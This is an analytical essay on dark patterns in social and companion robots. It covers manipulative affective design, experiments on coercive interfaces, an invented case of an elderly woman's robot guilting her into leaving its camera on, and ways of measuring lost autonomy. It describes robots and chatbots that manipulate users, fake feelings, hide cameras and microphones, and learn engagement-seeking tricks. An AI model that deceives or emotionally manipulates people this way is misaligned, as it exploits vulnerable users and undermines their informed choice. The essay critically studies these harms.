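# Dark patterns in human-robot interaction: when affective design reduces user autonomy

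## Social robots, dark patterns and user autonomy

A social robot is a physical robot built to interact with people through social cues, such as gaze, tone of voice, facial expression, posture and touch, which people read as coming from a living being. Examples include companion robots, robot toys, some care robots and robots that greet visitors in a lobby. A dark pattern is a recurring design choice that steers users toward actions they might otherwise refuse, usually for the provider's benefit. Researchers developed the idea for websites and phone apps and later applied it to robots. It is relevant to social robots because a cue that makes a robot pleasant to live with can also make the robot hard to refuse.

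The robots on sale vary a good deal. Casio America markets Moflin as a "furry smart companion" (*Comfort now comes in pink*, 2026). It weighs about 260 grams, moves only its head and does no chores. Sharp's Poketomo is a small talking character. A second version is due in December 2026 at 49,500 yen, plus a service fee from 495 yen a month (ケータイ Watch, *シャープのAIロボ「ポケとも」第2弾登場*, 2026). Sony's robot dog Aibo, whose current edition dates from 2018, can connect to a cloud service. Sony announced in June that it would stop selling Aibo in Japan, but not in the United States, once stocks run out (The Straits Times, *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan*, 2026). SwitchBot, which makes smart-home devices, plans to release a palm-sized robot pet in February 2027 that also operates household appliances (CoRRiENTE, *SwitchBot、AIペットロボット「KATAフレンズ mini」発表*, 2026).

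These robots differ from other gadgets in their affective design, which is meant to produce or respond to feelings in the user. Casio's Moflin is almost entirely affective design. Casio designed its responses to develop over repeated handling, so that it seems to grow attached to its owner. Sharp markets the new Poketomo on its personality, which is gruff but devoted to its owner. This is not sinister in itself, since someone who buys a Moflin wants comfort and presumably gets some. It becomes a problem when a designer produces the feeling to get something else from the user, such as a renewed subscription or a private detail.

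It is hard to say how many such robots exist. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, put 2025 sales of consumer service robots at almost 34.2 million, up 37 percent in a year (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). Most of these are mass-market domestic machines, and the federation gives no separate figure for social robots. Sony has not disclosed how many Aibos it has sold. The federation also counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) sold in 2025, and institutions and companies bought most of them to develop AI models, according to CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026). So the social robot a person meets at home today is probably small and shaped like an animal or a cartoon character. In public it is more likely to be a guide or an information point.

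### Why people respond socially to machines

Most owners of social robots know that the robot is not a person. In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, two communication researchers at Stanford, began to show that this knowledge has little effect on how people treat machines. They took a known finding about how people treat one another, replaced one of the people with a computer, and tested whether the finding still held. In one experiment, participants completed a session with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who gave their ratings on the same computer rated it more favorably than those who used a different one, much as people soften criticism when they deliver it face to face.

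This line of work became known as "computers are social actors". Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2024) stress in *Computers as Bad Social Actors* that people apply social rules to machines mindlessly, even when they can explain why doing so would be silly. The effect therefore differs a little from ordinary anthropomorphism, which is attributing human traits such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human. A person may be polite to a machine without believing that it has feelings to hurt. If Reeves and Nass were right, reminding users that a robot is only a robot may correct their beliefs without changing their behaviour much.

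Humanlike cues strengthen people's response to a machine. Some are part of its design, such as a face, a name, an expressive voice or a pause that suggests thought. Others come from what people hear about it beforehand. Alberts and colleagues cite social robots that companies advertise as friends or as the buyer's "next family member". Robots can use more of these cues than screens can. Alberts and colleagues quote a passage in which a robot's gaze, proximity and facial expression "push our Darwinian buttons".

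Age, personality and setting all affect how people respond to social robots. A robot that raises expectations and then fails to meet them can annoy users more than a plain one would. In one focus group about robot carers and companions, several older adults worried that toy-like robots would be patronising.

### Dark patterns on screens

Harry Brignull, a user experience designer, coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps that get people to do things they did not mean to, like buying something or signing up. Brignull has since replaced "dark" with "deceptive" and "manipulative", partly to avoid the word's negative associations. Alberts and colleagues keep the older term because many of the tactics involve no deception. This reasoning also applies to robots, since a robot that pleads with its owner may not be hiding anything.

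Several researchers then drew up lists of their own. Colin Gray and colleagues merged these into a single scheme covering more than 200 patterns, with five groups at the top:

- Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be, so that people give up. Baroni, Puska and Pereira (2026), in *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon*, show a settings page where turning off all notifications takes 32 clicks.
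- Sneaking hides, disguises or delays information that would have changed the user's mind. An example from the same catalogue is an installer whose fine print adds another company's software unless the user switches that option off.
- Interface interference uses layout to favour one option, as when a large bright "accept" button sits beside a small grey "decline". *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns* (2024) lists this as "false hierarchy".
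- Forced action makes people do something unrelated or unwanted before they can go on, for instance open an account just to look at a shop's prices.
- Social engineering works on cognitive biases and social norms. The familiar case is the notice that only two items remain in stock.

The scheme has two finer levels below the five groups. Meinhardt, Demharter and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Games! Exploring the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mixed Reality Scenarios*, explain that the middle level describes tactics without tying them to any medium, while the lowest describes how a designer carries them out in a particular one. The middle level therefore makes it possible to apply the scheme to robots, though the fit is imperfect. Nagging, the repeated interruption of a user to press for some action, was a separate group in an earlier list by Gray's team, but *Playful but Persuasive* (2025), which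 adopts the newer scheme, places it under forced action. It might need to be a separate group again for a robot that can follow someone around the home. Social engineering changes even more, because on a shopping site it is a line of text, whereas in a social robot nearly everything the user sees and hears is a social cue.

Dark patterns are common. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), by Arunesh Mathur and colleagues, found 1,818 instances on about 11,000 shopping websites. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2026), by Shi, Xiao and colleagues, cites another team's finding that 95 percent of the popular mobile apps it examined contained at least one. These counts do not show whether dark patterns work, because companies can also adopt tricks that have no effect.

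The best-known evidence for this is an experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), two researchers at the University of Chicago, in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. Participants, a sample of American adults weighted to match the census, spent ten minutes answering questions about themselves and their views on privacy. They then saw a screen that appeared to calculate a "privacy propensity score", and all of them were told that they had a heightened concern about privacy. Next, the researchers told participants that they had identified them and signed them up for a data protection plan, which would be free at first and then carry a monthly fee. The plan was fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

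The conditions differed in how hard it was to decline. The control group had a plain choice to accept or decline. In the mild condition, people chose between "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". Those who chose "Other options" could decline only by selecting a statement that they did not want to protect their data or credit history. The aggressive condition began the same way, but people who kept declining then saw up to three more screens of text with ten-second countdowns, followed by a final prompt to reconsider.

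Acceptance rose from 11 percent in the control group to 26 percent in the mild condition and 42 percent in the aggressive one. (Counting people who quit the survey as refusals lowers the last two figures to 25 and 37 percent.) Afterwards, the researchers asked people how free they had felt to refuse, on a scale where 7 meant perfectly free. Strahilevitz (2022) reported the averages in a presentation to California's privacy agency: 6.2 for the control group, 5.8 for the mild condition and 4.7 for the aggressive one. The mild design therefore more than doubled acceptance, while people felt almost as free to refuse as those in the control group. The aggressive design worsened people's mood and led 11.1 percent of them to quit the survey, compared with 1.5 percent in the mild condition.

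A second experiment, with 3,777 people, tested individual tricks. About a third of those asked a double-negative question ("Would you prefer not to decline...?") gave the answer that counted as acceptance, and half of them did not realise they had accepted anything. Price made no statistically significant difference, with 19.8 percent accepting at $8.99 a month and 17.3 percent at $38.99. In both experiments, less educated participants were more susceptible.

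All of this happened on screens, in a few minutes, with a company the participants had never dealt with. Nearly three quarters of participants in the second experiment also said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after the free month, although Strahilevitz suspects that far fewer would have done so. The percentages don't measure how much a robot could add. But the gap between how free people felt and what the design did to their choices seems likely to carry over to robots.

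### Nudges, anti-patterns and autonomy

People accept many designs that steer them. A nudge steers people without removing options, usually on the grounds that it is in their own interest, and relies on much the same psychology as a dark pattern. Alberts and colleagues distinguish the two mainly by whose interest the design is meant to serve, but acknowledge that the line is fuzzy. A reminder to eat well can shame the person it is supposed to help, and a feature that earns the company money can also be good for the user.

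An anti-pattern is a common design choice that harms users through oversight, without any attempt to steer them. Andrew Koenig introduced the term in 1995 for bad solutions that are repeatedly used in programming.

Suppose a companion robot reminds an elderly man to take his evening walk, as he asked it to. This is a welcome nudge. If the same robot droops and goes quiet whenever he turns down a paid upgrade, its maker has built a dark pattern. If it calls him "sweetie" in front of his guests because someone on the design team thought pet names were charming, that is an anti-pattern. He may well resent the pet name more than the drooping, so annoyance is a poor way to distinguish dark patterns from anti-patterns.

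Researchers disagree about how much a designer's intention should count. Baroni and colleagues use it to distinguish deceptive patterns from anti-patterns. Alberts and colleagues apply the term "deceptive pattern", regardless of intention, to any design that manipulates people by inducing emotions such as guilt or giving them a false picture of the system, through means or toward goals they did not know about or agree to. Work on chatbots has made it harder to defend intention as a requirement. Shi and colleagues include manipulative behaviors that emerge from a language model's training without anyone asking for them, and a robot that uses such a model to talk could show the same behaviors. In their study of 34 participants, which involved only chatbots, people often missed gentler tactics such as flattery because these looked like ordinary politeness. Outsiders can rarely establish what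 a designer intended, but they can more easily examine the effect on the user, which is usually described as reduced autonomy.

Autonomy here means the ability to decide for one's own reasons, with adequate information and a real chance to refuse. The Chicago experiments included a violation of each condition. The double negative deprived people of information, since many did not know what they had agreed to. The countdown screens left refusal possible but made it slow and tedious. The button that equated declining with not wishing to protect one's data gave people a reason that was not theirs. For a robot, the corresponding questions are whether the owner knows what a request is for and who gains from it, whether the owner can refuse without consequences, and whether the owner agrees because of the offer's merits or to avoid upsetting the robot. Separating manipulation from honest persuasion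 in harder cases requires finer tests.

### What a body changes

Alberts and colleagues searched for research on designers using social cues to manipulate users and found two papers, both about social robots. One was Lacey and Caudwell's 2019 paper, which first applied the idea of dark patterns to home robots. Neither paper examined how users experienced such designs, so much of the case for treating robots separately rests on what having a body allows a robot to do.

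Robots share physical space with people, and designers have long used that space to steer behavior. Baroni and colleagues give the examples of benches with a metal bar that stops anyone lying down and mall escalators placed so that shoppers have to walk past the storefronts. Unlike these fixtures, a mobile robot can time its approach and change its position, and it can stand between a person and the door. About a decade ago, Saul Greenberg and colleagues raised a related worry that public displays such as interactive billboards could exploit how close people come to them and collect data on passers-by without their noticing.

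Some evidence on how people feel about dark patterns in their physical surroundings comes from simulated mixed-reality glasses rather than robots. Meinhardt and colleagues showed 74 people videos of a city walk as if seen through these glasses, which lay digital images over the real street. All four dark patterns tested made viewers less comfortable and less willing to use the glasses than a version without them. One of the worst-received patterns hid a person's face to force registration. Manipulation in physical space may be easier to notice and resent than a cleverly worded button. But the study measured reactions to videos, not what people would do, and its patterns were blunt compared with a robot that looks sad.

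A shopping site records what a visitor clicks and types while the page is open, but a social robot keeps sensing for as long as it is awake. Moflin has touch sensors in its head and body, a microphone, a light sensor and motion sensors, according to manufacturer's data in *Casio Moflin Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026), and it needs them working all that time to respond to being held. The data does not necessarily leave the robot, but an owner cannot tell from its appearance whether it does. Casio emphasises that Moflin processes data locally, and the device has no Wi-Fi or cellular connection of its own, whereas Aibo can connect to the cloud.

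Unlike a website, a robot can lean against a user's leg or turn its head when someone comes in. Touch and approach are among the strongest social signals people exchange, and a robot can produce them while making a request.

Finally, a robot is harder to leave than a website. Closing a web page takes one click and isn't a social act. A robot has an off switch too, but Reeves and Nass's experiments suggest that using it on something that has just looked up and greeted you is a social act. Afterwards, the robot is still there on the shelf or in its charging bed, facing the room.

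## How to tell manipulation from persuasion in a robot's design

A robot can be hard to refuse without manipulating anyone, as can a friend or a person with a good argument. Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Persuasion can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, according to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper about chatbots. This distinction is harder to apply to a social robot than to a debate or a sales pitch, because most of what the robot does to influence its owner is neither an argument nor a lie. For example, a tilted head offers no reasons and usually doesn't misstate any facts.

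### What definitions of dark patterns have in common

The obvious place to look for criteria is in the definitions of dark patterns, but these turn out to disagree. Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, went through 20 academic papers, along with legislation and official reports, and found 19 definitions. They sorted the contents under four headings:

- properties of the interface, for instance that it is misleading or coercive
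- the mechanism that affects users, such as tricking them or subverting their intentions (13 different mechanisms in all)
- the designer's role
- who benefits and who suffers harm

No single element appears in every definition. Nine definitions omit the interface, four omit the mechanism, eight omit the designer, and ten omit both benefit and harm.

Several researchers also listed examples that did not meet their own definitions. Brignull called dark patterns "tricks" but included confirmshaming (making people feel guilty for declining an offer), which its targets always notice. Gray's team defined dark patterns as deceptive but listed nagging, although repeating a request is not inherently deceptive. Mathur and colleagues conclude that the term covers a family of related concerns that share no single feature.

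That may be true, but it won't help an engineer decide whether to make a robot whimper. The six attributes they use to describe individual designs are more useful. Four concern the choices on offer. A design can make one option more burdensome than another, remove options, treat some users worse than others, or hide the way it influences the decision. The other two concern information. A design can create false beliefs, or obscure or delay something the user needs to know.

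Suppose a robot droops whenever its owner says no. The owner can still give either answer, and the robot has said nothing false. Mathur and colleagues would probably classify this as an unequal burden, as they do confirmshaming, which attaches guilt to only one choice. A robot's burden is more likely to be a feeling, which is harder to measure than the extra clicks that websites more often impose.

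They ask separately why dark patterns are bad. A dark pattern can harm the individual's welfare through the loss of money, privacy or attention. It can harm everyone's welfare, for example by weakening competition or trust in honest sellers. It can also defeat the purpose of a regulation or undermine autonomy. These harms don't always occur together. If a robot gets a lonely man to take his tablets by pretending to be ill itself, it probably improves his welfare but undermines his autonomy, because he is now taking them for the robot's sake.

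Neither welfare nor autonomy cleanly separates manipulation from persuasion. To show that a robot's design reduced someone's welfare, a researcher has to know what would have been good for that person without it, and people's preferences are unstable and hard to measure. An autonomy test, as Mathur and colleagues admit, assumes an idealised person with plenty of time and information, and it rules out interference that does people good. Even so, autonomy matters more in affective design, because a robot can change someone's reasons for acting without costing them money.

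### Manipulation as hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) describe three existing philosophical views of manipulation: influence that bypasses rational deliberation, pressure too mild to count as coercion, and trickery. Their own account is closest to trickery. They argue that manipulating people means intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert when people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them.

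Persuasion and coercion are more open than manipulation. A persuader gives reasons and a coercer leaves only one sensible option, but in either case the target usually knows what is happening. Deception is one form of manipulation. Susser and colleagues give the example of a person who wants a partner to clean the house and invents a visit from the partner's mother. Nudges may or may not be manipulative. A nutrition label informs people openly, whereas a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level relies on their not noticing. Susser and colleagues call the cafeteria plausibly manipulative but allow that the benefit might justify it. In their view, manipulation is distinctive because people who discover it afterwards feel "played".

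Susser and colleagues say that merely telling people they are a target does not neutralise manipulation, because they would also need to know who is behind it, what the strategy is and why. By that standard, much robot behaviour that looks open is hidden, since the owner sees the cue but not the strategy. Imagine a robot that whimpers as its owner leaves the house. She hears the whimper, but she may not know that the maker tested several pitches and kept the one that delayed people longest, or that the robot whimpers more often in the week before her subscription runs out.

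The strategy can be simple. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that used a script matched to people's cultural background when asking them for help. People helped it for nearly 30 percent longer than they otherwise would have. A person listening to such a script would probably just think the robot was polite.

A looser definition appears in HRI Value Compass' *Autonomy*, part of a guide to values in human-robot interaction that draws on a literature review and focus groups. It defines manipulation as influence that is not fully transparent or not fully aligned with the user's own deliberation. The word "fully" makes this too broad. People don't explain why they are smiling, and users would find a robot that did so very annoying. Requiring that the influence exploit a weakness keeps the definition from covering every social cue.

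### Carrying the idea over to robots

Alberts and colleagues drop the requirement that manipulation be hidden. Their definition covers designs that manipulate people through means or toward goals they did not know about *or did not agree to*. Social dark patterns are designs that do this with social cues. They exploit people's tendency to treat an interface as an agent whose feelings and judgment matter.

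Because of the "or", a design can meet the definition without hiding anything. For example, a robot that sulks openly until its owner buys an add-on conceals neither the price nor the purpose of the sulking, but it still meets the definition because the owner never agreed to the sulking.

The definition is partly circular because it uses the word "manipulate" to define a kind of manipulation. It therefore relies mostly on consent to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, and it is not obvious what people consent to when they buy a robot pet. They presumably agree to be charmed by it, but this does not mean they agree to let it use that charm to get their contacts. Alberts and colleagues make much the same point about the phrase "it would make me happy if you would...", which may suit a companion or a toy but is more objectionable when a system uses it to get reluctant users to consent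 to something.

Another approach is to extend the idea of dark patterns from websites to robots. In *Identifying Dark Patterns in Social Robot Behavior*, Dula, Rosero and Phillips (2023) take the usual definition, a design that manipulates users into unintended actions, and apply it to people's relationships with robots. Companies have begun to make robots that identify emotions and respond with apparent emotion of their own. The resulting bond is one-way, from person to robot, and Dula and colleagues argue that designers could program dark patterns to exploit it. They worry most about children and older people. They don't establish that any particular product exploits the bond this way.

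Other categories of dark patterns from screens can also be imagined in robots. A toy robot could slip a product into a bedtime story, much as a shop's website sneaks an item into the basket. It could also refuse to play until it has learned the faces of everyone in the house, like a website that forces visitors to open an account. Berzuk and colleagues describe an example with no real equivalent on a screen, in which a robot can hand a person something but cannot take it back, so the person is stuck with it.

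The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2026) has since done something similar for AI chatbots, reviewing known dark patterns to identify which could apply to them. This method is good for identifying possible dark patterns, but a list drawn up for screens will leave out whatever screens can't do. For robots, that includes nearly everything involving touch or movement.

### Whether the designer's intention matters

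Definitions differ on whether the designer must intend to manipulate. In the 2021 review, eight of the 19 definitions include the designer's intention. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of how dark patterns affect AI agents that use the web, calls the intent to deceive or manipulate "central" to the definition. The account of manipulation as hidden influence also requires intention. But *Dark Haptics* (2025), a paper on manipulative vibration in phones, quotes a classification of 65 types of dark pattern, which includes designs that impair choice "regardless of the designer's intent".

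There is a decent case that manipulation requires intention. People distinguish between someone who cheats them and someone who gets in their way by accident. If only the effect counts, the con artist and the clumsy designer are classed together, which seems to leave no separate category for anti-patterns.

Apart from the difficulty of proving what a designer meant, the main problem with this view is that some robots learn from their users. Suppose engineers program a robot to seek longer interactions and let it try small variations in behaviour. After a month, the robot whimpers whenever its owner reaches for a coat, because whimpering has kept people at home a little longer. Nobody designed the whimper, and the company may not know about it.

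*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) calls manipulation intentional when designers build goals such as maximum engagement or compliance into the system, and unintentional when it emerges as a by-product of long personalised interaction. The learned whimper is a bit of both, because it emerged unplanned from a goal that someone chose.

Intention seems more useful for judging the company than for judging the robot. If a robot whimpers when its owner is about to leave, the effect on her is the same whatever the company's engineers intended. The company's blame depends on both what it intended and what it knows. Once it can see in its data that the whimper keeps people at home, leaving it in is a decision. A bill in the US Congress took a similar approach, covering designs with either the purpose or the substantial effect of impairing choice. Anti-patterns remain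 a separate category even when the robot is judged without regard to intention, because they harm users without steering them. An example is a robot that embarrasses its owner by using a pet name.

### When the pressure is out in the open

Philosophers disagree about whether open influence, such as a robot's undisguised pleading, can be manipulation. Susser and colleagues suspect that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one. Once people realise someone is trying to influence them, they can take this into account like any other consideration. Others, including Allen Wood and Robert Noggle, think manipulation can be open, and point to incentives that people find irresistible.

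The evidence, most of it from studies of screen interfaces, supports Wood and Noggle. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites research in which people identified a manipulative design and still reported that it had influenced them. Research on manipulative chatbot responses found the same pattern. In the Chicago experiment described earlier, people facing repeated countdown screens almost certainly noticed the pressure, yet 42 percent accepted the plan. For robots, the support is mainly argument rather than evidence. Berzuk and colleagues suggest that people respond to lifelike movement from infancy, so even well-informed users may be unable to resist forming a bond, much as viewers care about film characters they know are fictional.

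Emotional appeals can persuade without manipulating, because emotion is part of good reasoning. Susser and colleagues defend an account of autonomy that explicitly includes emotions and convictions in deliberation, alongside beliefs and desires, and this seems right. Fear of falling is a good reason to install a handrail. Someone who feels guilty about missing a friend's birthday has understood something about the friendship, and would reason worse without the guilt. A charity that shows a photograph of a flooded village arouses pity, and the pity is appropriate because the village really is flooded.

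The guilt that a drooping robot produces is different because the user has let no one down. Berzuk and colleagues also point out that people normally influence each other. A friend who pleads takes a risk and may be persuaded by the other person, while a robot risks nothing and can plead every evening in the same tone.

Pretending is acceptable by this standard. A child who comforts a whimpering toy may know, or half know, that it isn't sad, and this does no harm. The problem begins when a company ties the child's feeling to something else, such as making a purchase or granting a permission. How far displays like the toy's whimpering are deceptive is a separate and complicated question.

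### The robot that shames its owner into exercise

In *Designing Social Actors*, Alberts (2024) imagines a bus passenger eating a croissant when their fitness watch buzzes with a message that another rest day is "not what champions do". The passenger keeps eating but now feels ashamed. A home robot could deliver the same message with a disappointed look. Would that message be a nudge or a dark pattern?

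Influence can be manipulative even when it benefits the user. By the usual test, a robot that openly shames its user into exercising is nudging, because exercise is good for people. Alberts and colleagues note that the literature on nudging has stretched to include fear, shame and social pressure. Susser and colleagues consider a well-meaning manipulator who subtly gets someone to eat better and exercise. The target is healthier but no longer understands why he acts as he does, and they count this as a harm even if the benefit sometimes outweighs it. Their objection largely doesn't apply to open shaming, since the target knows exactly why he went for a run. But open shaming is still subject to Alberts's objection that how a system treats a person matters even when its aims are good.

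Consent affects whether a design counts as manipulative. Alberts and colleagues would not call a mechanism dark if people use it on purpose to keep to their own goals, but they might if a mental health app had an unpleasant form of encouragement switched on by default. Someone who sets a robot to behave like a drill sergeant has therefore consented to harsh treatment. If he only ticked a box saying "help me get fit", he has agreed to the goal but probably not to being sneered at.

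Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, imagine Breakthrough, an app that helps people free themselves from social expectations by prompting them to reflect on their goals. A user named Cordula embraces it, stops seeing several old friends and trains for a triathlon. She endorses all of this on reflection. Klenk and Hancock think that the app has manipulated her but that she is still autonomous. If they are right, manipulation does not always reduce autonomy, and researchers have to show empirically when it does. Cordula may not really have been manipulated, since the app does more or less what it promised. Even so, finding a manipulative feature in a robot does not show whether its owner has lost any autonomy, or how much.

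It helps to ask separately whether a robot's behavior is manipulative and whether it is wrong, as *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) does for chatbots. A robot that fakes disappointment to get its owner off the sofa without his consent is manipulating him. Whether this is an overbearing nudge or a dark pattern depends on whose interest it serves, which is hard to tell while the company and the user both want him to exercise more. It becomes easier to tell when their interests differ, such as when his physiotherapist tells him to rest. If the robot still shames him, to keep up his streak and the company's daily usage figures, its earlier behavior was probably a dark pattern too.

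Shame may not be the most effective tool. In a study of a companion robot for people drinking alone, summarised by HRI Value Compass, participants followed the robot's suggestions more readily when it was engaging than when it acted as a moderator, and rapport made it even more persuasive. Presumably, rapport would also make a robot more persuasive if it encouraged people to drink more.

### Four questions

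Each of the following four questions draws on criteria that several of the works cited here use, but none of those works sets out the questions in this form.

1. **What does the cue make the user feel or believe, and is that warranted?** Fear of a real danger passes, while guilt toward a machine that cannot be hurt does not.
2. **Does it work through reflection or around it?** An emotion can draw attention to something relevant, or it can push everything relevant out of mind.
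3. **Whose interest does the act serve?** Often it serves both the user's and the provider's, in which case the revealing moments are those when the two diverge.
4. **Can the user notice, refuse and leave without penalty?** Penalties include lost functions and repeated requests, and also being made to feel cruel.

Andriella and colleagues come close to this list. They think influence can be acceptable when it is open, helps users toward their own goals, and lets them refuse knowing what is at stake. They don't ask whether the feeling is warranted, though unwarranted feeling is often the problem with affective design.

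The questions measure different things, so adding the answers into a score is of little use. A design is manipulative if it creates an unwarranted feeling that crowds out reflection. Manipulation that serves the user's interest is a misguided nudge, while manipulation that works against it is a dark pattern. How easily users can refuse shows how much choice they have left, and a design can fail on this alone. A robot that asks politely but stops working for anyone who says no is coercing people more than manipulating them. The list omits the designer's intention for the reasons given above.

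### A camera at bedtime

In an invented case, Ruth is 74 and lives alone with a companion robot that has a camera behind its eyes. The camera can detect a fall and alert her daughter. The manufacturer also trains its software on footage from people's homes and wants more, especially footage recorded at night. At bedtime the robot asks Ruth whether it may keep the camera on.

In a plain request, the robot tells her in its ordinary voice that the camera could detect a fall, that the company would keep the footage to train its software, and that she can refuse tonight or any other night. This request is unobjectionable. Any worry she feels about falling is reasonable at her age, what she believes about the camera is true, and she can weigh her safety against her privacy. She knows that the arrangement benefits both her and the company. If she refuses, the camera turns off and nothing else changes.

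**In a warm request,** the robot gives Ruth the same facts, but it uses her name, softens its voice and says it would like to look after her tonight. Ruth feels cared for. Her feeling is partly warranted, because the robot really can detect a fall, even if it doesn't care about her. She still has what she needs to think the decision over, though the tone makes her more likely to agree. The request serves the same interests as before. Refusing is easy, though it may feel slightly ungracious. This seems acceptable on a single night. After a year, she may be responding only to the tone and no longer to the facts, and it is less clear whether the request is still acceptable.

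**A hurt request.** This version is a dark pattern. The robot now mentions falls but leaves out the training. When Ruth says no, it lowers its head, says it thought they looked after each other, and asks again. She feels guilty although she has let nobody down, and she is now thinking about how to stop feeling unkind instead of about cameras. She might benefit from the fall detection, but the omission and the second request mainly help the company get its footage. She notices the sulking but can't tell what it is for. To refuse, she has to say no twice and then go to bed in the same room as the drooping robot.

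The robot trembles, says that it is afraid of the dark and begs Ruth not to close its eyes. It mentions neither falls nor footage. Ruth pities the robot, although it isn't frightened, and she may come to believe that the camera is there for its comfort. The plea gives her no information about the camera to consider. The company gets its footage, and any gain in her safety is incidental to what the robot said. She is free to refuse, but she would have to leave the robot whimpering in the dark. She may leave the camera on even if she knows that the robot is a machine.

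Small changes to the facts would change these verdicts. If the footage never left the robot, and Ruth's daughter chose the frightened plea because her mother ignores sensible advice, the plea would still be manipulative. But it would mainly serve Ruth's safety, making it a paternalistic nudge that the daughter might reasonably defend. If the robot instead made the plain request, then refused to play the radio for the rest of the evening because Ruth said no, the penalty would make it a dark pattern even though the wording was faultless.

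### Measuring the loss of autonomy

All of this rests on guesses about what Ruth would feel. The simplest check is to assign the four versions to different owners at random, with the plain request as the control, and count how many leave the camera on. Luguri and Strahilevitz, who ran the Chicago experiments, proposed calling a design a dark pattern if it more than doubles acceptance, because any given acceptance is then probably due to the design. Mathur and colleagues discuss this threshold. In the first Chicago experiment, 11 percent accepted the plain offer, 26 percent the mildly manipulative one and 42 percent the aggressive one. If neither manipulative design put off anyone who would have accepted the plain offer, the mild one accounts for 15 of every 26 acceptances (58 percent) and the aggressive one for 31 of every 42 (74 percent).

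The threshold works less well for a robot that people already like. If 60 percent of owners agree to the plain request, no other version can double that rate. The fall in refusals would be more informative, since a drop from 40 percent to 10 percent would mean that three quarters of those who would have refused had given in.

The choice of control also matters. Mathur and colleagues suggest taking the baseline from regulation or users' expectations, from a nearly identical design without the suspect feature, or from a competitor's product. For robots, the obvious choice is the nearly identical design, in which the same machine says the same words without trembling. But the control robot still has its big eyes, so the comparison measures the effect of the trembling and not that of the face. Another group could answer the same question on a tablet, which would show what the robot's body contributes.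 The participants should also resemble the people who will live with the robot, which for many companion robots means older adults or children.

A difference in choices is not enough to show a loss of autonomy, because good information changes choices too. Owners who hear about the risk of falls may well leave the camera on more often, and with good reason. Researchers therefore also need to ask whether owners knew their options and what would happen to the footage, and what they think swayed them. Researchers who study cookie banners have also asked whether users knew which choices they had. If few owners can say what the footage is for, the design has probably hidden something. But the design may still be manipulative even if most owners can, since people can recognise pressure and still give in.

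*All in one stroke?* (2021) proposes studying separately whether users can recognise a dark pattern, whether they can resist it and whether they find it acceptable. The frightened plea might be easy to recognise but hard to resist. *Towards an Understanding of Dark Pattern Privacy Harms* (2021) suggests measuring the effort it takes to avoid or overcome the design. On a website, that effort could be measured in clicks or seconds. For Ruth, the measure would have to include how hard she finds it to turn away from the robot.

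Regret takes longer to measure. A researcher could return after a week, explain how the request worked and who gained from it, and ask whether the owner would make the same decision again. This comes fairly close to testing whether people endorse their reasons on reflection, and it would also identify owners who feel they were manipulated. The test is far from perfect. People also regret choices they made freely, so researchers would need to compare the regret rate with the control group's. A devoted owner may also defend everything the robot does, as Cordula would no doubt defend her app.

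The manufacturer is unlikely to see any of this in its own figures. Andriella and colleagues warn that behaviour which erodes autonomy tends to look like success on measures of engagement and compliance. If the manufacturer compared the four bedtime requests by how many cameras stayed on, for example, the frightened plea might well score highest. Andriella and colleagues call for long-term studies that measure autonomy, confidence and retained skills directly.

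## False feelings and hidden abilities

When Ruth's robot claimed to be afraid of the dark, it gave a false impression of what it could feel and drew attention away from its camera's purpose. Few people would defend hiding that purpose, but philosophers disagree about whether the pretended fear is deceptive and, if so, whether it is wrong.

### Three types of deception

Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, calls a robot deceptive when it uses a signal in a way that breaks the expectations people attach to such signals, and this serves some ulterior end. The signal can be a sentence or a humanlike cue. The end may belong to a very sophisticated robot itself, but it is more likely to belong to the company behind it. Danaher sorts deceptive signals by what they are about:

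- External state deception concerns the world outside the robot. For example, a medical robot might exaggerate a patient's illness to sell unnecessary treatment.
- Superficial state deception suggests a feeling or ability that the robot lacks, such as the fear that Ruth's robot professed.
- Hidden state deception conceals an ability or internal state that the robot does have. Danaher's example is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera goes on recording.

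Danaher spends little time on external state deception because he thinks the ordinary rules about lying cover it. If a doctor may not frighten a patient into needless treatment, neither may a robot. He complains that critics treat the other two types as one, although each can occur without the other. If the robot with the averted eyes can see through them, they don't suggest an ability it lacks. A toy with painted eyes looks as if it can see when it can't, but it conceals no ability.

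Sætra, another researcher who writes about social robots, rejects this division. *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2025) summarises his objection that the two types are linked because people infer a robot's hidden states from its superficial ones. For example, a robot might yawn and shut its eyes while its microphone stays on, so that its apparent tiredness hides the fact that it is listening. The division is still useful because the remedies differ. A company can correct the impression about the microphone by telling people that it is on, but telling them that the yawn is fake probably changes much less.

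### What a robot's eyes suggest

The robot with the averted eyes comes from *Averting Robot Eyes*, a law review article by Margot Kaminski and three colleagues. Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger built on the article with the idea of dishonest anthropomorphism, humanlike design that misleads users about what a robot can do, sense or feel. According to *Block that metaphor* (2018), they wanted a taxonomy that engineers could use to build privacy into household robots from the start. Their paper, *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019), identifies basic types of dishonest anthropomorphism and the harms each can cause.

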